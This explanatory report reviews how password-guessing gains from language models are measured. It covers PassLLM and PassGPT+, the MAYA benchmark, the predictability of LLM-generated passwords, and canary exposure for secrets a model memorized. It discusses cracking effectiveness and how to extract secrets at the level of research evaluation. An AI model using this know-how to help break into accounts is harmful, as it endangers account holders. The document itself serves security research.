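Real systems can easily generate passwords with probabilities that differ from those the network computes. *PassGPT+* (Anand, Lakshmanan and Yari, 2026) adapted the small language model GPT-2 to passwords. Its program picks the first character at random from a fixed set, then chooses each further token from the 50 most probable ones. The correct weights for its output would have to reflect that whole procedure.

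Other guessers provide no probabilities. PassGAN (Hitaj and Ateniese, 2017) trains two neural networks against each other. A generator turns 128 random numbers into a string of up to ten characters, and a discriminator learns to distinguish the generator's strings from leaked passwords. The generator gets better at imitating real passwords, but neither network calculates how likely the generator is to produce a particular string. The researcher therefore has no weights to add up and can't tell which strings rank above the target. Estimating probabilities by counting how often each string comes up would work only for the most common strings, since a string with a probability of one in a billion may not appear in a billion samples.

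Cracking programs such as Hashcat, which apply rules to word lists, don't fit the estimator either. But unlike PassGAN, they try their guesses in a definite order, and Liu and colleagues cite tools that estimate a password's position in that order without listing every guess.

Researchers can still have PassGAN generate a fixed number of strings and count how many test passwords appear among them. They usually report this as a match rate, the share of distinct test passwords that were guessed. *MAYA* (2025), a benchmark for generative guessers, counts the passwords guessed after one million to 500 million outputs. Anand and colleagues report match rates even for models that do provide probabilities, which lets them include PassGAN in the comparison.

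Hitaj and Ateniese argue that comparisons should focus on how many passwords a technique eventually finds rather than how quickly it finds them. An attacker can run a fast tool first and switch to PassGAN when that tool runs out of guesses, and a cheap hard drive can store about a trillion guesses prepared in advance. Their argument is reasonable for an offline attack on a fast hash, but a guesser that needs millions of outputs to do well is of little use to an attacker who has a hundred attempts at a login page.

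The estimator also works poorly when the attacker already knows something about the secret, such as its length or some of its characters. The guess number should then count only candidates that fit this knowledge, so the researcher has to discard most of the model's random samples. Zou, Wang and Duan, in *Success Rates Doubled with Only One Character* (2026), report that ten million samples from one model typically left between 0 and 16 usable strings, far fewer than the 10,000 usually recommended.

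They instead sample uniformly from the candidates that fit, measure the share to which the model assigns a higher probability than the target, and multiply that share by the number of candidates. Looser conditions, such as a website's minimum password length, are easier to handle. Dell'Amico and Filippone used their own estimator for passwords that had to meet such rules and only had to increase the sample size.

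### One model's guesses and the best possible attack

The estimator uses only the model's probabilities, which may be far from how often people choose each password. Suppose 70% of a website's users have the password "bluebird". The model in the table still gives it a probability of 0.125 and ranks it behind "123456" and "sunshine". An attacker who knew how common "bluebird" was would try it first.

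A guess number under one model therefore doesn't measure how hard a password is for the best possible attacker. It can be too low or too high. Among the ten accounts in the first example, guesser B happens to try "liverpool" first, while an ideal attacker would start with "123456" and reach "liverpool" later.

Blocki and Liu's *Towards a Rigorous Statistical Analysis of Empirical Password Datasets* sets limits for the ideal attacker. Calculating them requires a sample of passwords that users chose independently, but no model of how people build passwords. For small guess budgets, the upper limit is the curve taken directly from the sample, plus a small allowance for chance. This works because the thousand most common passwords in a sample always open at least as many of the sample's accounts as the thousand most common among all users.

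The lower limit from testing the sample's most common passwords on 25,000 others stops rising once the attacker has tried every password in the list. To set limits beyond that point, Blocki and Liu count how many passwords occur once in the sample, how many occur twice, and so on. They then use linear programming, a standard optimization technique, to find the lowest and highest success rates among the distributions consistent with these counts, and use those rates as the limits.

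For the Yahoo passwords, the simpler methods show that an ideal attacker with 262,144 guesses per account would open between 34.1% and 35.6% of the accounts. With 67 million guesses, the best limits on that share are 61.8% and 77.7%. Small samples give much less precise estimates, because with 10,000 passwords the lower and upper limits move apart quickly as the number of guesses grows.

Real guessers can help raise the lower limit, because the ideal attacker does at least as well as any of them. Blocki and Liu let an attacker try every password in the sample and then continue with a neural network's guesses. For passwords from the website Brazzers, this raised the lower limit at 10¹⁶ guesses from 58.6% to 96.3%.

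When they make fewer guesses, real guessers find far fewer passwords than an ideal attacker would. Blocki and Liu found a large gap for 000webhost and also a gap for Brazzers. With about 2.1 million guesses per account, the best guesser they compared found 42% of the Brazzers passwords, while an ideal attacker would find at least 58%. The comparison included a neural network, a PCFG and the cracking programs Hashcat and John the Ripper.

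Researchers sometimes combine several guessers to imitate a more skilled attacker, and count a password as found if any of them would find it within the budget. Blocki and Liu show that even this can greatly underestimate what an attacker could do. On passwords from the website Neopets, an attacker who tried the most common passwords in a large enough sample of the site's other passwords soon did better than five guessers combined.

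With 524,288 guesses per account, an attacker who learned from a sample of ten million Neopets passwords found 10.7% more passwords than one who learned from a sample of one million. Part of the gap between real guessers and the ideal may therefore reflect what the attacker knows about a particular site's users, and a better model trained on the same data might not close that part.

According to Liu and colleagues, the limits for an ideal attacker also diverge rapidly at budgets of around 10⁷ guesses, while their own limits for a single model can remain fairly close together even at 10²⁴ guesses. At very large budgets, researchers can therefore estimate quite precisely how many passwords a given model would find, but not how many the best possible attacker would.

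## How much better do language models guess passwords, and can the published figures be compared?

Language models trained on leaked passwords usually guess better than older methods. The reported advantage ranges from a few percent to almost 50 percent, and it can disappear when the attacker has few guesses. Small models without such training have done far worse than simple rules. These results are hard to combine into one measure of how much language models help an attacker, because researchers used different passwords and baselines and allowed anywhere from ten to a trillion guesses.

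### Guessing one person's password

Some of the largest reported gains come from targeted guessing, in which the attacker knows something about the victim. Zou, An and Wang (2025), in *Password Guessing Using Large Language Models*, describe PassLLM, a way of turning general language models such as Llama and Qwen into password guessers. It uses low-rank adaptation, which leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, here on leaked passwords. They tested it on 11 data sets and compared it with the best earlier method in four situations:

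| What the attacker knows about the victim | PassLLM's margin over the best earlier method |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing (trawling) | 2.87–17.07% |
| Personal details | 15.10–45.98% |
| A password from another account | 6.31–13.87% |
| Personal details and other passwords | 13.44–36.14% |

Given users' personal details, PassLLM guessed the passwords of 12.54% to 31.63% of ordinary users within 100 guesses. An online attacker could realistically make 100 guesses, because that is the NIST limit on consecutive failed login attempts.

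The margins in the second row must be relative, because a method that finds at most 31.63% of passwords can't be 45.98 percentage points ahead of another. If both ranges come from the same tests, the gain is about 1.6 to 10 percentage points, so an attacker who tried 1,000 ordinary users would get into about 16 to 100 more accounts than with the earlier method.

The baseline is the best method in the research literature. An attacker who had been using a simpler method would gain more from PassLLM, so the margins don't measure a typical attacker's gain.

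Guess counts also don't measure speed. Language models need a lot of computation for each guess, so Zou and colleagues trained a smaller model to imitate the large one. This made trawling 11.5 times faster without significantly reducing the success rate. An offline attacker could make many more guesses in the same time, but the number of guesses needed to crack a password would hardly change.

### Small models without password training

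*When Intelligence Fails* (Rehman, Shah and colleagues, 2025) tested three small language models that had no special training on passwords. The researchers used a program to invent 20,000 user profiles with names, birthdates, hobbies and email addresses, then asked each model for ten likely passwords per profile. TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), did best, finding 1.34% of the passwords. The other two found 0.64% and 0.57%. Five older methods found between 17.0% and 31.1%, also with ten guesses.

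Even the 1.34% figure overstates the models' success, because Rehman and colleagues ignored capital letters and symbols when they compared a guess with the password. None of the models produced an exact match, so a real login page would have rejected every guess.

The older methods' scores are hard to interpret as well. The description of the data set lists the profile fields but doesn't explain how the program made the passwords. If the program just joined a name to a birth year, a rule that does the same would succeed for that reason alone. Some of the figures also conflict. For example, the rule-based method finds 21.9% in the results table and 33.07% in the discussion.

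This test doesn't show how well current frontier models guess passwords, because they are far larger and more capable than TinyLlama. It also doesn't show that small models are bad at guessing. *LLM-Guided Prompt Evolution for Password Guessing* (Mazin, Zorin and colleagues, 2026) used a version of PassLLM with only about half a billion parameters, fewer than TinyLlama. Training on leaked passwords may therefore matter more than size at this scale, although the two tests differ in too many other ways to prove it.

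### The lead can change with the number of guesses

PassGPT+, the adapted version of GPT-2 from the previous section, shows how an advantage can depend on the number of guesses allowed. GPT-2 had already learned from ordinary web text before Anand and colleagues trained it on passwords. To test whether this knowledge of language helps, they compared PassGPT+ with PassGPT, which Rando, Perez-Cruz and Hitaj (2023) had trained on passwords alone. They also included the cracking program Hashcat with a standard set of rules.

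Anand and colleagues set aside about 2.4 million RockYou passwords of at most ten characters and counted how many each guesser found:

| Guesses | Hashcat | PassGPT | PassGPT+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 0.0095% | 0.010% | 0.0093% |
| 100,000 | 0.092% | 0.050% | 0.085% |
| 1 million | 0.69% | 0.50% | 0.78% |
| 10 million | 4.65% | 4.25% | 5.66% |
| 100 million | not reported | 19.37% | 22.53% |

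Hashcat finds about 8% more passwords than PassGPT+ with 100,000 guesses, but PassGPT+ finds about 13% more with a million and 22% more with ten million. With 10,000 guesses, they differ by about five passwords out of 2.4 million. Anand and colleagues ran each test only once, so that difference could easily be due to chance.

As the number of guesses increases, the advantage over PassGPT grows in percentage points but shrinks in relative terms. It is 0.28 points (56%) at a million guesses, 1.41 points (33%) at ten million and 3.16 points (16%) at a hundred million.

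Even the smallest budget in the table is a hundred times the NIST limit for online guessing, so the results are relevant to offline attacks but don't show which guesser would do best on a login page.

The results also don't show that knowledge of ordinary language caused the improvement. PassGPT+ has 12 layers where PassGPT has 8, and it was trained on its passwords three times instead of once. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test these changes separately. They also took PassGPT's figures from the original publication instead of running that model on their own test passwords.

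Anand and colleagues also tested PassGPT+, without retraining it, on a similar number of passwords from a 2020 collection, after removing any that also appeared in RockYou. It found 17.72% of them. Most of its ability therefore carried over to passwords that became public eleven years later, which makes the earlier result more convincing.

### Four old complaints about cracking results

Bonneau reviewed three decades of password cracking in 2012 and listed four problems with the published results: poor comparability, poor repeatability, dependence on the evaluator and unsoundness. Most of these problems also apply to published results for language models.

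According to Bonneau, researchers rarely reported password-guessing results in a form that others could compare with earlier ones. Most studies had broken 20% to 50% of accounts with lists of about a million to a billion entries, but each used a different list size. Some reported how long their software ran instead of how many guesses it made. Bonneau had to convert the results himself to plot them on one graph, and he knew of no earlier comparison of this kind.

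Tests of newer guessers vary even more. At the upper end, *MoPE* (2025), which combines several specialized password models, uses Monte Carlo estimation to help cover budgets of up to a trillion guesses.

| Source | Largest budget | Passwords to find |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rehman and colleagues | 10 per person | Invented users' passwords |
| Zou and colleagues, with personal details | 100 per person | Real users' passwords |
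| Mazin and colleagues | 20,000 | RockYou passwords |
| Anand and colleagues | 100 million | Distinct RockYou passwords of up to 10 characters |
| *MAYA* | 500 million | Distinct passwords of up to 12 characters from eight leaks |
| *MoPE* | 1 trillion | Passwords from several leaks |

Margins over rivals don't solve the problem, because margins from different papers can't be added together. For example, two papers test methods for guessing a person's new password from an old one. *Pass2Edit* (2023) reports a success rate of 24.2% within 100 guesses. *Targeted Password Guessing Using k-Nearest Neighbors* (Li and Wang, 2026) reports 25.40% for ordinary users, also within 100 guesses, and describes its method as 8.52% to 119.0% better than its rivals. Yet 25.40% is only about 5% higher than the 2023 figure. Even that small difference isn't a reliable measure of progress, because the two papers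 may have tested passwords of different difficulty.

Results were hard to repeat because so many details could vary. The cracking program John the Ripper had appeared in 21 versions since 2001 and offered 20 word lists and many settings. Other researchers had used commercial software that nobody else could examine. Zou and colleagues have made PassLLM easier to check by releasing *Artifact for our paper* (2025), a package of code and two trained models that can reproduce some of the main results. Researchers can't offer the same check for a commercial model that runs only on its provider's servers, since the provider may change or withdraw it.

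Estimates of password strength are unsound when they are based on length and character types, like the NIST rule that gave "password" and "jcb82" the same score. Tests that count real matches avoid this problem, but strength meters still have it.

### The evaluator's choices

Bonneau's remaining complaint, that results depend on the evaluator, is the most serious for measuring uplift. A cracking result depends on both how strong the passwords are and how well the researcher's tools suit them. In the MySpace case described at the beginning, a better word list alone made the attack about a hundred times more efficient. The same researchers tried word lists in different languages on passwords from different countries, and the lists' efficiency varied by a factor of a hundred to a thousand.

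The wording of a language model's prompt can have a similar effect. When Mazin and colleagues changed only PassLLM's instruction, the share of RockYou passwords it found within 20,000 guesses rose from 2.02% to 8.48%. A test with only the original instruction would therefore have underestimated the model by a factor of about four. According to Mazin and colleagues, PassLLM's developers had reported that the prompt hardly mattered.

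The 8.48% is probably somewhat too high. Mazin and colleagues tried about a hundred instructions and chose the best by their scores on the same test passwords, so some of the best instruction's lead may be luck. But the average instruction in that series scored 6.89%, more than three times the original result, so luck can't explain most of the improvement.

The baseline is just as sensitive. Ur and colleagues noted that many researchers ran cracking tools with default settings, which makes passwords look harder to guess than they are. Earlier studies had clearly ranked models that predict each character from the previous few first, PCFGs second, and tools such as John the Ripper last.

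This ranking didn't hold when Ur and colleagues configured all the methods carefully and gave them the same training data. The character-by-character model was only slightly ahead at first, and the PCFG later overtook it on passwords that met typical requirements. The best configurations of John the Ripper and Hashcat often did about as well as both, and sometimes better.

Comparing a carefully tuned language model with a tool on default settings will overstate uplift, because the tool's real users are likely to have better settings. Uplift will be understated if the researcher tunes the tool carefully but puts little work into the model's prompt.

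Ur and colleagues also found that a single automated method underestimates what an experienced attacker can do. The professionals they hired adjusted their approach as they worked and found more passwords than any one automated method, though often only after billions or trillions of guesses. The researchers got a realistic approximation of the professionals' results by running several well-configured methods and counting a password as found as soon as any of them guessed it.

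A better baseline for skilled attackers would probably combine several existing methods, taking the earliest correct guess for each password. Researchers could then measure how much a language model adds. *MoPE* includes such a combined guesser and treats it as an upper limit on current performance, but the experiment on Neopets passwords showed that real attackers may exceed that limit.

The choice of guesser matters less when comparing large sets of passwords. Ur and colleagues found that most well-configured guessers led to similar conclusions about, for example, whether one password policy produced stronger passwords than another. This finding doesn't help in measuring uplift, because uplift is a comparison of the guessers themselves.

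### What a match rate leaves out

Even two figures for the same passwords and the same number of guesses may measure different things. The share of accounts guessed depends on how many people chose each password, but a match rate counts each distinct password once. Researchers remove duplicates from the test set so that a few popular passwords don't dominate the result.

The ten accounts from the first example have six distinct passwords between them: "123456", "sunshine", "liverpool", "dragon" and the two random strings. The two guessers then score as follows:

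| Guesses | Accounts A opens | Accounts B opens | Match rate of A | Match rate of B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30% | 20% | 17% | 17% |
| 3 | 60% | 70% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 80% | 80% | 67% | 67% |

The match rates are equal in every row, even where the shares of accounts differ.

The difference is much larger in real leaks. RockYou had about 32.6 million accounts but only 14.3 million distinct passwords. Guessing "123456" would have opened 0.9% of the accounts but added only 0.000007 percentage points to a match rate over the distinct passwords. An attacker with ten guesses per account cares almost entirely about common passwords like this one, so a match rate is a poor guide to online attacks. It better measures how well a guesser finds the many rare passwords that remain after the easy ones.

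Most researchers also remove any overlap between the training and test passwords, to check that a model can do more than repeat what it has seen. Anand and colleagues removed the shared passwords from the test set, but their training and test sets are still split almost exactly 80 to 20, as planned, so they can't have removed many. The file they started from probably listed each password only once.

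If a leak still has its duplicates, this step removes most of the popular passwords, because a password with thousands of users will almost certainly appear in both parts. The result then measures how many more passwords a guesser finds after the attacker has tried everything on an existing list. That comes close to measuring uplift over a plain list, but it isn't the share of accounts the attacker would break into.

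The match rate also depends on the size of the test set. Each guess can match at most one distinct password, so 20,000 guesses could find at most 0.84% of the 2.4 million passwords that Anand and colleagues used. Mazin and colleagues report 8.48% for 20,000 guesses, ten times that maximum, so their test set must have been much smaller or must have counted popular passwords more than once. The two papers' match rates can't be compared, even though both describe the share of RockYou passwords that a language model found.

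For the same reason, the low match rates at the top of the PassGPT+ table make the model look worse at small budgets than it is. With 10,000 guesses, its match rate was only 0.0093%, but it found about 220 passwords, or 2.2 per hundred guesses. With 100 million guesses, the match rate rose to 22.53%, but the model found only 0.5 passwords per hundred guesses, about 537,000 in total.

### Six models under the same conditions

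Corrias and colleagues built the benchmark *MAYA* to try to remove such differences. They reimplemented six neural guessers and tested them on eight password leaks from services in several countries, which took more than 15,000 hours of computing.

They prepared every leak in the same way. They removed passwords that were too long or contained unusual characters, then put 80% of the rest into the training set and 20% into the test set. Next they removed duplicates from the test set, and then deleted from the training set every password that also appeared in the test set. Earlier researchers had usually deleted the overlap from the test set instead, so changing the training data also changed the test set.

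The table gives the average share of distinct test passwords that each model found with 500 million outputs, for passwords of up to 12 characters. The averages for common and rare passwords leave out two leaks that contained no repeated passwords.

| Model | All passwords | Most common 5% | Least common 90% | 11–12 characters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FLA | 49.21% | 83.37% | 47.03% | 11.6% |
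| PassGPT | 37.21% | 68.20% | 34.51% | 12.58% |
| PLR-GAN | 14.88% | 36.86% | 13.61% | 0.24% |
| PassFlow | 12.76% | 31.20% | 12.28% | 0.00% |
| VGPT2 | 11.79% | 32.83% | 10.83% | 0.05% |
| PassGAN | 8.85% | 27.87% | 8.75% | 0.07% |

A newer architecture doesn't guarantee better guesses. FLA clearly performed best, yet it is the oldest of these models. It dates from 2016 and uses a type of neural network that was common before transformers. PassGPT has a more modern design and also builds a password piece by piece, but it was ahead only on the longest passwords. VGPT2 contains parts of GPT-2, but it did worse than some models that don't.

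Part of FLA's lead comes from never repeating a guess. Only about 73% of PassGPT's 500 million outputs were distinct, which left about 366 million different guesses. Anand and colleagues counted only distinct guesses, so a budget of 100 million in their test means 100 million different passwords, whereas in *MAYA* it would include any repeats.

PassGPT's results on RockYou show how much such choices can change a figure. PassGPT found 48.85% of the test passwords in *MAYA*, but the table from Anand and colleagues lists it at 19.37%. *MAYA* allowed five times as many outputs and included longer passwords, and the two figures come from different test sets.

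Even under *MAYA*'s uniform conditions, the advantage of neural guessers over older tools varies from leak to leak. Corrias and colleagues conclude that the best neural guessers outperform those tools on average, but on the two smallest leaks, Hashcat beat every neural model except FLA. On LinkedIn and 000webhost, the hardest leaks, a PCFG came within a few percentage points of FLA.

The older tools may also have had a disadvantage on large leaks. Corrias and colleagues limited Hashcat to the same number of guesses as the other guessers. Hashcat applies all its rules to one word before moving to the next, so with a long word list it reached the limit after covering only a small part of the list. For John the Ripper, they drew guesses at random from its output. Both choices are understandable, but an experienced attacker might get more out of these tools.

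The choice of training passwords could matter more than the choice of model. PassGPT's result on RockYou fell from 48.85% to 13.77% when it was trained on 000webhost passwords instead of other RockYou passwords. FLA's fell from 60.47% to 26.72%, well below PassGPT's 48.85%. PassFlow, one of the weaker models overall, outperformed PassGPT in tests across languages and cultures. Bonneau's complaint about evaluators' word lists also applies to training data.

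*MAYA* makes the six models comparable with one another, but its figures don't give the share of accounts each would crack. It removes passwords from the training data if they also appear in the test data. A model may therefore have to guess "123456" without having seen it, although an attacker would already have that password on a list.

### When language models choose the passwords

A guess number can also fall because the password itself is more predictable. People now ask language models for passwords, and coding agents sometimes put model-generated passwords into the code they write. In *Vibe Password Generation* (2026), the security company Irregular reports asking Claude Opus 4.6 for a password in 50 separate conversations. The model gave only 30 different passwords, and one of them came up 18 times.

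These passwords mix letters, digits and symbols, and strength calculators gave one of them about 100 bits of entropy, the kind of estimate Bonneau considered unsound. Irregular estimated about 27 bits from how often each character appeared in each position, compared with 98 for a truly random password of that length. For a password from GPT-5.2, it used the probabilities the model assigned to each character and estimated about 20 bits instead of 120.

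Those figures are Shannon entropies, so they may greatly overstate the attacker's work. If one password makes up 36% of a model's answers, the min-entropy is 1.5 bits, and a single guess would open about a third of the accounts with passwords from that model and prompt. The 36% comes from 50 conversations, so the true share could be from about a quarter to a half. Raising the temperature to the maximum Claude allows made little difference, as the same password came up twice in ten attempts.

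Other models produce similar patterns. The security company GitGuardian found that 96% of the passwords from one Llama model contained the same six-character sequence.

An attacker usually doesn't know which accounts have such passwords, and they may be a small minority. But trying a few of them takes almost no effort, and the attacker doesn't need a language model to do it, because the most common ones fit on a short list. Attackers would gain whether or not they use AI, so the gain might not show up in a comparison between the two groups. Tests on RockYou can't detect it because those passwords leaked in 2009, long before people could ask a language model for a password.

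## Has guessing entropy been used to measure what a language model gives an attacker?

Yes, guessing entropy has been used to measure how much a language model helps an attacker in one narrow way, by revealing secrets it memorized from its training data. Such a secret might be a credit card number in somebody's email, and an attacker with access to the model may need far fewer guesses to find it. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) measured this reduction by comparing the guesses an attacker needs with and without the model. They called the measure exposure, and researchers were still using it in 2026.

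Researchers tested a model by planting their own secrets, called canaries, in its training data.

### From guesses to bits

One of the canaries used by Carlini and colleagues is the sentence "The random number is", followed by nine digits. The candidate space is every possible sequence of nine digits, so its size N is one billion. They picked one sequence at random, added the sentence to the training text and trained the model. Then they calculated the probability the model assigned to each of the billion possible sentences, and sorted them from most to least probable. The canary's rank is its position in that list.

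An attacker without the model has no reason to try one number before another, and needs about N/2, or 500 million, guesses on average. An attacker with the model can work down the sorted list and reaches the canary after as many guesses as its rank. The model therefore cuts the work by a factor of

(N / 2) / rank

Taking the logarithm turns this factor into bits:

log₂ N − log₂ rank − 1

Carlini and colleagues dropped the 1 to simplify later calculations, which leaves

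exposure = log₂ N − log₂ rank

For a nine-digit number, log₂ N is about 29.9:

| Rank of the canary | Guesses without the model ÷ guesses with it | Exposure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 500 million | 29.9 bits |
| 1,000 | 500,000 | 19.9 bits |
| 1 million | 500 | 10.0 bits |
| 500 million | 1 | 1.0 bit |
| 1 billion | 0.5 | 0 bits |

Because of the dropped 1, exposure is always one bit higher than the real saving. A canary in the middle of the list has an exposure of 1 bit, although the model hasn't saved the attacker any guesses.

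The rank is a guess number, with the model as the guesser. Exposure compares one secret's guess number with an average over all the secrets the researchers could have planted. To describe a model rather than a single secret, they have to plant several canaries.

Dividing the rank by N gives the share of candidates that the model puts at or above the canary, and exposure is the negative logarithm of that share. An exposure of 10 bits means that the canary is in the top 1/1,024 of the list. Researchers can estimate the share from a random sample of candidates instead of ranking them all. This fails for a canary near the top, because the sample will probably contain no candidate ranked above it. In that case, Carlini and colleagues fit a skewed bell curve to the candidates' log-probabilities and calculate how much of the curve lies beyond the canary. This estimate has no upper limit, so for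 a nine-digit number it can exceed 29.9 bits, the maximum from exact ranking, when the canary is much more probable than the other candidates.

### What the planted secrets revealed

The model in the nine-digit test was tiny. It had about 600,000 parameters and was trained on 5 megabytes of financial news. The canary ranked first among the billion candidates and was about fifteen times as probable as the second-ranked candidate, which differed from it by one digit.

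Memorization began early in training. In a test on a tenth of the text, exposure was 3 bits after one pass and 8 bits after three. An exposure of 8 bits reduces the attacker's guesses by a factor of more than 100. In another test, exposure peaked when the model was best at predicting new text. The model was therefore memorizing the canary while its predictions were still improving, and stopping training earlier wouldn't have prevented it.

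Carlini and colleagues also tested Smart Compose, a Google product that suggests how to finish sentences in emails and was trained on the emails of millions of users. The canaries were phrases of five or seven random words, with one or three unknown words in the middle. The rarest canaries left no measurable trace, but one planted 10,000 times reached an exposure of about 10 bits. Exposure depends only on the order of the candidates, so 10 bits means that the phrase ranked in the top thousandth. Carlini and colleagues describe it as 1,000 times as likely as another random phrase, but exposure doesn't measure relative likelihood. With three unknown words from a vocabulary of 20,000, an attacker would still need about eight billion guesses to reach the canary.

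To check whether high exposure matters in practice, they tried to recover canaries from a space of about 2³⁰ candidates, using a search program that reads the model's probabilities. The search always succeeded when the estimated exposure was above 33 bits and never when it was below 31, so recovery became possible at about the point where the canary became the most likely candidate.

Carlini and colleagues also tested real secrets. They used the emails of the energy company Enron, which a US regulator had released and which contain credit card and social security numbers. They trained a separate model for each employee who had sent such a number. They report exposures of 10 to 52 bits for ten numbers, three of which they could recover.

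Standard techniques against overfitting did not prevent memorization, but differential privacy did. Differential privacy limits how much any single training record can change the model and adds noise to hide whatever influence remains. It reduced exposure from 31.0 bits to between 1.1 and 3.2 bits, but made the model's predictions somewhat less accurate.

These models were small even for 2018, but larger ones also memorize canaries. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B on customers' questions to a bank. They planted four-digit codes in the training answers. When each code appeared 16 times among about 10,000 training examples, at least half of the planted codes ranked first among all 10,000 possibilities.

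### How many guesses remain

Canaries with the same exposure can take very different numbers of guesses to find. An attacker needs one guess to find a canary with an exposure of 10 bits if there are 1,024 candidates, but almost a million if there are a billion candidates. An attacker limited to 100 attempts at a login page would succeed in the first case and fail in the second.

In the Enron results, for example, Carlini and colleagues recovered a social security number with an exposure of 32 bits but not a credit card number with an exposure of 36 bits. A social security number has nine digits, so 32 bits puts it at the top of the list of possible numbers. There are 10¹⁶ possible sixteen-digit card numbers, so 36 bits still leaves about 146,000 guesses.

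The size of the space also sets the highest possible exposure, and researchers choose very different sizes. *Decomposing Memorization Reduction in Privacy-Preserving Fine-Tuning of SLMs for CSIRTs* (2026) compares each planted network address or similar identifier with only 100 variants, which limits exposure to 6.7 bits. The small set is justified because the variants share part of the original, such as the beginning of the address, so learning only the general pattern doesn't raise a model's score.

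In one experiment, Schwarzschild and colleagues compared each code with 19,999 others drawn from 2⁴³ possible codes. A code that ranks first has an exposure of 14.3 bits. It is probably near the top 1/20,000 of all possible codes, but that fraction still contains about 440 million codes.

Carlini and colleagues deliberately kept the size of the space in the measure, arguing that revealing one secret out of a vast number does more damage than revealing one of a few dozen that an attacker could try one by one. That is sensible for a privacy warning, but an exposure figure is of little use for comparing attackers unless the researcher also reports N, so that readers can work out the number of guesses left.

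Some secrets have no obvious set of candidate values. In *Secrets Everywhere*, Kouam, Boyadzhiev and Rieck (2026) studied models that predict where people will go next. Random sequences of places make implausible journeys, so a model would rank a real journey above them even if it had never seen that journey. Kouam and colleagues instead compare each person's movements with realistic alternatives taken from people with similar habits. The number of plausible alternatives differs from person to person, so exposures can't be compared between people.

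Passwords that people choose pose the same difficulty. Almost any model of English would rank "liverpool" above random nine-letter strings, whether or not its training data included the word as somebody's password.

### What chance alone produces

An exposure above zero is not evidence of memorization. Jagielski (2023), in *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure*, calculated that if a model ranked the candidates at random, the median exposure would be about 1 bit, the mean would be about 1.44 bits, and a quarter of the canaries would have 2 bits or more. *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (2026) also gives 1.44 bits as the expected exposure of a canary the model has not memorized.

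The mean is higher than the median because each halving of the rank adds one bit, so a few canaries near the top raise the mean. Jagielski prefers the median for this reason. A high score by chance is also more likely when there are many canaries. If the ranks were random, about one canary in 1,024 would reach 10 bits, so a single score that high among a thousand canaries doesn't show that the model memorized it.

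Jagielski also shows how to turn exposure into a limit on privacy. Differential privacy has a parameter, ε, and a higher ε means a weaker guarantee. If each canary appears once in the training data, then

ε ≥ ln 2 × (median exposure − 1)

For instance, a median exposure of 4 bits means that ε is at least 2.1, before correcting for sampling error. If the median is 1 bit, as expected by chance, the lower bound is zero. If the researchers planted each canary several times, they have to divide the bound by the number of copies.

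### Ranking first without appearing in the output

A model can rank a secret first and still not write it when asked. In the nine-digit test, the canary began with a 2, but the model's most probable first digit was 0. A program that always takes the most probable token would miss the canary, just as it missed "bluebird" in the earlier example.

Schwarzschild and colleagues measure exposure and exact recovery separately, since exposure is not a probability of recovery. In one of their smaller models, canaries that appeared 16 times reached the maximum exposure, and the model wrote them out much of the time but not always. They recommend reporting both measures.

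Which figure matters more depends on the attacker's access. Exposure applies to an attacker who can see the model's probabilities and knows both the secret's format and the text around it. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that real systems usually return only the most likely output, and that an attacker may not know the context. An attacker who sees only text would have to sample repeatedly or try different prompts. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested only certain prompts and settings, and others might have worked, so a failed attempt to recover a secret doesn't show that it is safe.

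### How the secret appeared in training

Exposure varies greatly even for the same model and the same kind of secret. These are the median exposures of four-digit codes that Schwarzschild and colleagues planted in GPT-OSS-20B's training data, out of a maximum of 13.3 bits:

| How each code appeared in training | Median exposure |
| --- | --- |
| 64 times, with the code visible in the question | Below 1.2 bits |
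| 16 times, with the code hidden from the question | 13.3 bits |
| 8 times, hidden, in the first fifth of training | 3.7 bits |
| 8 times, hidden, in the last fifth of training | 13.3 bits |
| 4 times, hidden, like all the other canaries | 3.4 bits |
| 4 times, hidden, alongside canaries that appeared more often | 13.3 bits |

The first row is the most surprising. When the question contained the code, the model learned to copy it into the answer instead of memorizing it. After 64 repetitions, the model still showed almost no knowledge of the code when the researchers removed it from the question.

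The effect of timing can reverse when the learning rate, which scales the model's adjustments, falls during training. The results in the table come from training at a constant rate. When the rate fell, canaries in the first fifth of training had a median exposure of 8.8 bits, and those in the last fifth had 1.3.

A company could therefore unintentionally plant canaries in a way that gives its model a low exposure. Schwarzschild and colleagues advise auditors to vary these conditions and check whether their conclusions change. They make no general claims about absolute risk from their own results.

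### Guesswork before and after an observation

Exposure is a version of a more general measure in information theory of how much an observation reduces the work of guessing. *Tail Exponents of Conditional Guesswork via the Method of Types* (Girish, Motter and Telatar, 2026) defines conditional guesswork as the number of guesses it takes to find x after seeing y, when the guesser tries the most probable candidates given y first. The observation y might be part of a password, some personal details or the output of a language model.

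For example, guessing a random four-digit PIN takes 5,000.5 guesses on average, but only 500.5 for someone who has seen the first digit. Seeing that digit therefore cuts the average number of guesses about tenfold, a reduction of 3.3 bits.

This theory assumes that the guesser knows the exact probabilities given the observation. Exposure instead uses the model's own ranking. Carlini and colleagues point out that better strategies may exist, so an attacker could save more guesses than exposure suggests.

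Comparing averages also brings back the problem with guessing entropy. Two different clues might help an attacker at the invented service, where two popular secrets cover three quarters of the users:

| What the attacker learns about each user | Average guesses | Success with one guess | Success with two guesses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 125,002 | 50% | 75% |
| Which of the two popular secrets the user has, if either | 125,001 | 75% | 75% |
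| Half of the rare strings that the user doesn't have | 62,502 | 50% | 75% |

The first clue saves less than one guess on average, or practically zero bits, but it lets an attacker with a single guess open 50% more accounts. The second clue saves a full bit but doesn't help an attacker who stops after two guesses.

Girish and colleagues study attackers who stop early, using the probability of success within a given number of guesses. In their example, each character of a password is drawn independently from a set of 100, and some characters are more common than others. An attacker sees each character with probability 0.5 and otherwise guesses the most common one, which is right about 12% of the time. The attacker therefore has a 56% chance of getting each character right, and about a one in a million chance of getting all the characters of a 24-character password right. Without the leak,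 a 7-character password would give at least the same protection. Their theorem covers any small number of guesses, but it is exact only in the limit of very long passwords.

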